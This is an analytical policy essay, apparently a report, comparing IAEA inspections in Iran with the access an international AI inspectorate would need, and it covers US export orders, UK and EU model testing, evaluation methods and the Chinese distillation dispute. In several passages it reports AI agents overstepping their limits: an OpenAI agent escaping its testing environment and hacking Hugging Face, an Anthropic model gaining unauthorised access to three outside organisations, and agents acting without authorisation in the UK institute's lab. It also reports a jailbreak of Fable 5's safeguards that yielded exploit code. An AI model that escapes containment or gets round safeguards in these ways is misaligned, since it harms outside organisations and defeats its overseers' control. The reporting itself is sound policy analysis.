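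After June 2025 Iran barred inspectors from every bombed facility. On 19 August the agency gave notice of inspections at three undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran and the agency also agreed on a process for resuming checks at the damaged ones. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that Iran cancelled that agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November. The resolution, backed by governments that wanted inspectors to return, gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to refuse them access.

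Field work resumed on 1–3 June 2026 with a routine visit to the power reactor at Bushehr, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). On 10 June the Board adopted a new resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It states that for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about Iran's previously declared material. Later that month Iran refused to negotiate with Grossi at talks in Switzerland, according to RT's *Tasnim* (2026). In July Grossi still hoped to resume inspections within weeks, according to RIA Novosti's *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026). But in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors again visited only Bushehr, on 12–15 September.

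The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency assumes that one bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which fits Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not been able to since June 2025. By November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks.

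IAEA inspectors have never seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency acknowledged in a report of 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

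Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the loss of access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting on 19 November and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Najafi is right that the attacks caused the sudden break. But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for the 17 months since, and the Board insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable, because one of the four governments demanding access bombed those sites and could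 learn from an inspector's report what had survived.

Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while President Donald Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed, and the agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" for a return. Meanwhile the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on the Iranian programme, and Iran wrote to the agency to stress the confidentiality of its work. The reward may well produce leads. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors could check a lead by visiting the site and taking swipe samples, but now the agency would have to judge a tip about the missing uranium from satellite images and the word of whoever supplied it.

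## Who controls an AI inspectorate's access to models

IAEA inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium because Iran kept them out of the sites. An international agency that checked compliance with rules on advanced AI could lose access even faster. It would need to examine models that run on a developer's own servers, where the developer can cut off any user, and the developer's home government can order it to do so. After the US government gave such an order in June 2026, one American company's strongest models became unavailable overnight to every customer in the world.

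### From ordinary use to the weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces through training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers keep their weights secret and let customers send requests to their models over the internet. Model access, the ability to test a model, can range from sending requests as a customer does to having the same access as the developer.

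In AI, unlike at the IAEA, "safeguards" means a developer's defences against misuse. Some come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block such requests or the answers to them.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send requests, as a customer does | How well the safeguards hold | What the model could do without them |
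| Safeguards removed | Send requests to a version that does not refuse or block them | What a thief, or a user who defeated the safeguards, would gain | Skills that appear only after more training |
| Further training | Train the model on examples of the tester's choice | How easily someone could undo its safety training | How the model arrives at its answers |
| View of the internals | Follow the model's reasoning and internal signals as it works | Signs that it recognises a test or conceals something | Anything the developer leaves out of the view |
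| Weights | Run and alter the model on the tester's own machines | All of the above, without the developer watching | How the developer trained it, and any stronger model still in the laboratory |

Ordinary access to a model can differ greatly from access without safeguards, as two products of the American company Anthropic show. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. A tester with an ordinary account who asked Fable 5 to break into a practice network would therefore mostly be measuring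 Opus 4.8.

Deeper access is riskier for the developer. Each outsider who holds an unprotected version adds a way for it to leak, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole product. Developers therefore have good reason to keep outside tests on their own servers, but testers must then trust that the model they are testing is the one customers use. The IAEA reduces its reliance on this kind of trust by having its surveillance cameras digitally sign their images, so that inspectors can check the images are authentic.

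Nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access developers have given them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government sent it a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce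 Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world, and these models had not previously been under any export control.

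American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". An international inspectorate would have staff from many countries, as the IAEA does, so an order like the one of 12 June would bar most of them from testing models, even in the developer's own offices.

Allied governments had no special standing under the order. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic mentioned no exception for it or any other allied body when describing the order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months in talks before it could test Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not have given it the model while the order was in force. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit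 in France that month, but they did not discuss the order, according to RUSI.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had much to lose from the order, so its account should be read with some caution. But the government has not published a competing account, and others could repeat the comparison with commercially available models.

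### What Anthropic agreed to

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

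According to DW, the terms in Lutnick's letter were that Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He also wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean that a model does what people intend.

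Anthropic promised to give US government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards. It also offered them computing capacity and staff to work beside their testers. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

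According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the department had halted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. It probably made the decision before a full technical assessment, or without relying on one.

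The end of the licence requirement did not restore foreign partners' previous access. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the wider group of Glasswing partners, domestic and international. Foreign organisations no longer formally needed a licence, but they were still waiting for Anthropic and the government to agree on their access.

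### Britain and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, again only to Glasswing partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to Britain's institute before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

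Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, so its motive is unconfirmed. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration, but the reports mention no instruction from Washington. Anthropic may also have been reacting to the institute's account in August of unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in its laboratory. That explanation is weaker, because OpenAI received the same criticism and continued to supply its models. The British government played the matter down. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told the publication that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

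The institute had tested Anthropic's models before. In April it published an evaluation of a preview version of Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web. If the Financial Times is right, the institute could not test Mythos 5.1 in this way before the launch.

The test of GPT-6 Astra shows that Britain still has access to some American models, but each company decides model by model whether to grant it. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on companies volunteering "has no teeth". That is a little harsh, since voluntary access was enough for the April evaluation and the test of GPT-6 Astra, but it gave the institute no way to insist on seeing Mythos 5.1. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision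 to withhold it a "worrying precedent" and noted that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a model shown only to American government testers may be tested less thoroughly.

The EU was further behind. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, days after Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet access.

### A preview in Washington and a law in Brussels

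Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". Officials first wanted 90 days, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026). The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified process to measure their hacking ability. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

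Under this arrangement, the American government gets access to a model first and works with developers to select the partners who receive it early. The order does not exclude foreign institutes or international bodies from that group, but it does not guarantee them a place.

Outsiders cannot check how the preview works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but officials then declined to produce key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release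 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is good reason to classify the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to stay under the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rules on who may see a model and when. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) reports that one purpose of the framework is to clarify who may have access, and those rules directly affect foreign governments.

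Voluntary cooperation may also take place under government pressure. The executive order disclaims any power to require licences, yet ten days later the Commerce Department in effect imposed one on Anthropic under another law. RUSI concludes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". It adds that a company has little leverage to refuse once the government has labelled it a supply-chain risk, as the Department of War did to Anthropic in February.

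The EU relies on a published law, the AI Act. RUSI cites Articles 91 and 92, which let the EU's AI Office demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require access to them and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and a developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

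In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that the AI Office had used its power to demand information, sending requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The first went to developers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

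The European Commission does not seem to have used its power to examine a model. A spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, though formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through talks with Anthropic.

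The law may also apply too late in a model's life. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that both incidents fall outside it because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could examine models on the European market but would struggle to get access to unreleased ones, which the American preview covers.

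RUSI found that developers hesitate to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. They are more willing to give access to Britain's institute because it cannot fine them. An international AI agency would face the same trade-off, since developers would volunteer less access if it could punish them, and it would have to compel more by law.

### The American case for restricting access

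The best argument for restriction is that access to a dangerous model is itself dangerous. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. A tester who can use Mythos 5 freely has that capability, whereas an IAEA inspector who visits an enrichment plant does not leave with a working centrifuge. An AI agency would also employ people from rival countries, whose governments might press them for what they had learned. The United States has particular reason to expect this, because its intelligence services used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

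Speed also matters because a government can lift a suspension but cannot take back what an attacker has learned. Officials learned of a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, when the company described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order may also have reflected a fear that a group linked to China would use the technique to reach Mythos, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this claim to anonymous sources. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the department's work as keeping America the global leader in AI while "safeguarding our security".

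These reasons justify a short pause better than they justify a rule based on nationality. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards works equally well for an American criminal, and a vetted tester at an allied institute is among the people least likely to misuse it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is sound, the order also kept very little from China, because a Chinese model could do the same things.

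Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, gives a more political reason. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes relying on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He expects more refusals like the one over Mythos 5.1. His argument would apply more strongly to an international agency with legal authority over American companies than to an institute that publishes test results.

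Restricting access has drawbacks for the United States too. Cameron Kerry, acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, thinks the order damaged foreign trust much as the leaks did. Virkkunen called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry reports that governments in some 46 countries are funding about 135 projects to build their own AI. Few of these projects are likely to match the strongest American models soon, but they give Washington a commercial reason not to repeat the order often.

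### How far an AI agency could defy the host country

To test an unreleased American model without its safeguards, an AI agency would need the developer to cooperate and the US government not to object. The developer might well agree, because a favourable report from an international body would help it sell abroad. But if the government objected, the Commerce Department could send a letter like the one of 12 June, which Anthropic complied with the same day even though it thought the letter was a mistake.

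The agency could still test any model on sale through an ordinary account, unless Washington cut off every foreign customer, as it did for 18 days. It could also run models whose developers publish the weights. Many of these are Chinese, and RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. The agency could therefore inspect the weights of some Chinese models but test the strongest American ones only by using them. Its most detailed criticism would tend to be of Chinese models, and Chinese diplomats could complain of bias, much as Russian diplomats have complained about the IAEA's reliance on Western intelligence.

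The host could directly influence which models the agency saw, when it saw them and how deeply it could test them. It would have less control over the agency's findings, because it cannot undo a test the agency has already run, but it could withhold the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, so if the host withheld new models after an unwelcome finding, the agency's knowledge could be out of date within three months. The IAEA is less exposed to this problem, because an inspector who offends a government can expect the same plant to be there the next year.

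Most states have a treaty duty to admit IAEA inspectors, and the Board of Governors can take a refusal to the Security Council. No tester of American models has such legal backing in the United States, and a developer that refuses access under a voluntary scheme breaks no rule. The EU's powers come closer to the IAEA's, but their force depends on a developer's wish to sell in Europe. If Washington forbade a company to serve foreigners at all, the company would have no European sales of that model to lose. The threat of a fine can persuade a company to comply, but it gives the EU much less influence over a government that has ordered the company to refuse.

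The IAEA has also been able to turn to one government when another shut it out, as it did with the American photographs of the North Korean sites. If the United States shut out an AI agency, the agency would lose the cooperation of the country that hosts the developers and is also the most likely source of expertise for testing their models. It would then have to rely on governments that had tested the same model themselves or had spied on the company that built it.

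## Evaluation tools and intelligence about rivals' AI

An AI agency with full access to a model would still need a way to test it. Developers and a handful of governments have built most of the testing methods, so a new agency would probably have to borrow them. For a model it could not access, the agency would depend on what governments had learned by testing it or by spying on its developer. The United States has published test results and accusations about Chinese AI, which give some idea of what the agency would receive.

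### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It needs a set of tasks, software to run the model on them, a way of scoring the answers, and a threshold if anyone is to act on the result. People choose each of these, and their choices affect the result.

In April 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). A health ministry might have tested medical advice instead. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about level with two-month-old American models.

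The software gives the model its tasks and tools, and stops the model when it has used up its allowance. For the hacking tasks, CAISI allowed a million "weighted tokens", a measure of how much text a model reads and writes. A tight allowance penalises a model that works slowly but well. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular software test tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of settings like these.

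To combine the scores, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about 14 times V4's odds of success on a given task.

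The formula gives each model a single ability score for all subjects, which fits V4 poorly. The table shows simple averages of CAISI's percentages in each field.

| Field | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 79.5 | 69.5 | 59 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 82 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
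| Mathematics | 3 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.3 |

CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, with which a simple average puts V4 7.7 points behind Opus 4.6. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally would shrink the gap to 4.8 points, because three of them cover mathematics, where V4 does well. Both weightings are reasonable, and CAISI chose the one less favourable to V4. But it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

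The choice of threshold can matter even more. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The most capable models had done so in six and seven of ten. A rule restricting any model that can complete the attack would cover K3, but a rule restricting only models that succeed in at least half their attempts would not. Foreign governments cannot see where the United States sets its own threshold, because the NSA's measure of hacking ability is classified.

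### Inspect and the network of AI institutes

CAISI ran V4's longer tasks on Inspect, open-source software that Britain's institute released in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result, and can then run the same test on many models. CAISI used the ready-made agent that Inspect includes for work that takes several steps. This program lets the model reason, act, read the outcome and try again.

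An American agency tested a Chinese model with Inspect, which is British software, and DeepSeek's engineers could download the same code, read it and run it themselves. The enrichment monitor that the IAEA installed at Natanz was much harder for outsiders to check, because few laboratories could build or test one. Inspect's maintainers still have some influence over method, since testers in a hurry tend to accept default settings, which may suit some models better than others. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) because it did not tune its set-up for them.

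In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union launched a network of AI institutes. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI.

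The network began with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the test, which covered the model's general academic knowledge, its faithfulness to documents it was given, and its command of several languages. Like the exercises in which nuclear laboratories all measure the same material, a joint test helps show whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the tester. Meta had published the weights, so the institutes did not need its permission.

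China is not a member of the network, although its companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models. The network can show that partners of the United States agree on a method, but a Chinese official has little reason to treat their agreement as neutral.

### American tests of Chinese models

In autumn 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. It also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task. In a separate test, the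 same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to be explained by his wording. But his department both promotes the American industry and runs the tests, and he used the results to encourage customers to buy American AI.

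The political measure is easier to dispute. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives. Customers may well want to know this, but the measure cannot detect a model that repeats another government's talking points. The result also depends on the language of the test. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

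The V4 evaluation of May 2026 was more restrained. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier but called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which a body seeking only to disparage Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish.

The most direct criticism came from The Decoder, a German technology site. Its article *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasted CAISI's picture of a widening gap with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be about eight months, so the widening is the site's reading of a chart.

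Most other estimates of the lag are shorter than CAISI's eight months. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The software organisation Mozilla estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's institute had put open models four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These estimates cover different models and skills, but American models lead in all of them.

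Independent results on hacking are closer to the government's. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, on a test of writing working exploits for flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an estimate for the research group Epoch AI, Barry also found a clear gap.

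K3 was close to the best at other work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on office tasks such as spreadsheets and presentations, though it was slow and expensive to run. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. The British and American institutes had tested only hacking, a sensible priority for security agencies, but a government that relied on their paper alone would have underrated the model.

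The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, because they wanted to measure the most each model could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account would find that Fable 5 passes blocked hacking requests to an older model, while K3 attempts them. Ranking the models by how much they would help an ordinary user, rather than by capability, might well have put K3 higher.

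K3 is the last Chinese model that CAISI is known to have evaluated publicly. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported instruction to stop publishing as early as June. By November the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and no published research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring it prominence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. An agency that depended on the centre's public reports would already have stopped receiving new ones.

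### The distillation advisory of September 2026

Evaluations show what a rival's model can do, but governments also use intelligence to explain how the rival built it. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

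The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate technique but object to how the six companies allegedly got the material. They say the companies used resold accounts and networks of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to evade American companies' regional limits and terms of use. They also say the six extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. According to the agencies, MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding assistant into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

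The advisory lists models, periods and skills for each company, and readers can check some of these against public dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But they also date R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant newer versions, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they gave. The mistake does not refute the accusation, but it suggests that somebody merged several findings without checking the dates.

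The claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 narrowly passes the same check. Because of the American order in June, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That may be long enough for the final stages of training, when developers often add examples of good answers.

K3's weak hacking results, which The Decoder thought supported the allegation, are equally consistent with Moonshot having put less effort into K3's hacking ability. They fit the allegation because Fable 5 blocks most hacking requests, so its answers would teach a student model little about exploits.

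China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations were groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress its companies. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that the advisory "provided no evidence". The ministry's defence only partly answers the complaint, which concerns disguised accounts and broken terms of use as well as distillation itself. The newspaper's objection is stronger, because the agencies described what the companies did without publishing the account records that would prove it.

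An AI agency asked to settle the matter would need those records, and American developers hold them. The accusers would therefore rely mainly on evidence from the accused companies' commercial rivals, a problem the IAEA seldom faces. China could supply its companies' training data, but files selected by an accused state prove little, as Iran's example showed. Inspectors could not settle the matter by examining the published weights either, because so much AI-written text now circulates online that a model can resemble Claude even if its developer never used a Claude account.

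In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) added to the secret evidence with a report that has a classified annex. The report concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect. Like Iran with the laptop documents, Chinese companies cannot answer evidence they have not seen.

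The advisory could also interfere with testing. It urges American companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. An inspectorate that sent thousands of test questions from an ordinary account would look much like a distiller. It might receive deliberately worse answers and report that the model was weaker than it is.

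### US and Chinese intelligence in a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed plan for using intelligence in AI verification. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models that were already ordinary in 2025.

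An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Member countries' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips using supply records, electricity use, open sources, whistleblowers and their own secret intelligence gathering. Owners could keep at most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities.

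Inspectors can check a tip about chips, like one about centrifuges, by going to the building and looking. The low limit on chips makes tips more necessary, however, because seventeen chips fit in three servers, which no satellite could distinguish from ordinary office equipment. The draft also bans some research on better algorithms, for which inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. To check a claim that a team had secretly worked on a forbidden method, they would have mostly files and testimony to examine, as with the laptop documents.

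Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to be able to check each other independently. This would be better than relying on a single supplier of intelligence. When Russia doubted American claims about Iraq, it had information to offer the IAEA, and under the draft each of the two main suppliers would have a strong motive to expose the other's false claims. Other countries would have less protection. If Washington and Beijing both accused a company in a third country, its government would face two suppliers that also ran the council. And if both wanted to overlook the same violation, the technical body might never learn of it.

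The plan is not close to adoption. Its authors admit that the political will does not exist, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

### An agency that relied on American or Chinese tools

Of the four things a supplier can influence, American support would most affect which cases an AI agency examines. The four CAISI evaluations described here all judged Chinese models against American ones. An innocent reason is that CAISI could run open-weight models such as V4 without permission, but tested American models largely in private, by agreement with their developers. Even so, an agency that relied on published American results would have much more information on DeepSeek than on Anthropic.

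The agency would get the same results only when Washington chose to release them, and Washington has released very little since the summer. The agency would also inherit the benchmarks, the weighting and the idea that agreement with Beijing's talking points is a defect worth measuring.

Test results seem harder to bias, at least when others can repeat the tests. American results on hacking broadly match independent ones, and CAISI published findings that favoured DeepSeek on price. The risk of bias is greatest where a rule depends on a narrow margin. Suppose an agreement imposed extra checks on any model within six months of the frontier. CAISI's estimate that V4 is eight months behind would exempt it, while DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months would include it. The American estimate would then favour the Chinese company, so a biased measurement does not always help its maker.

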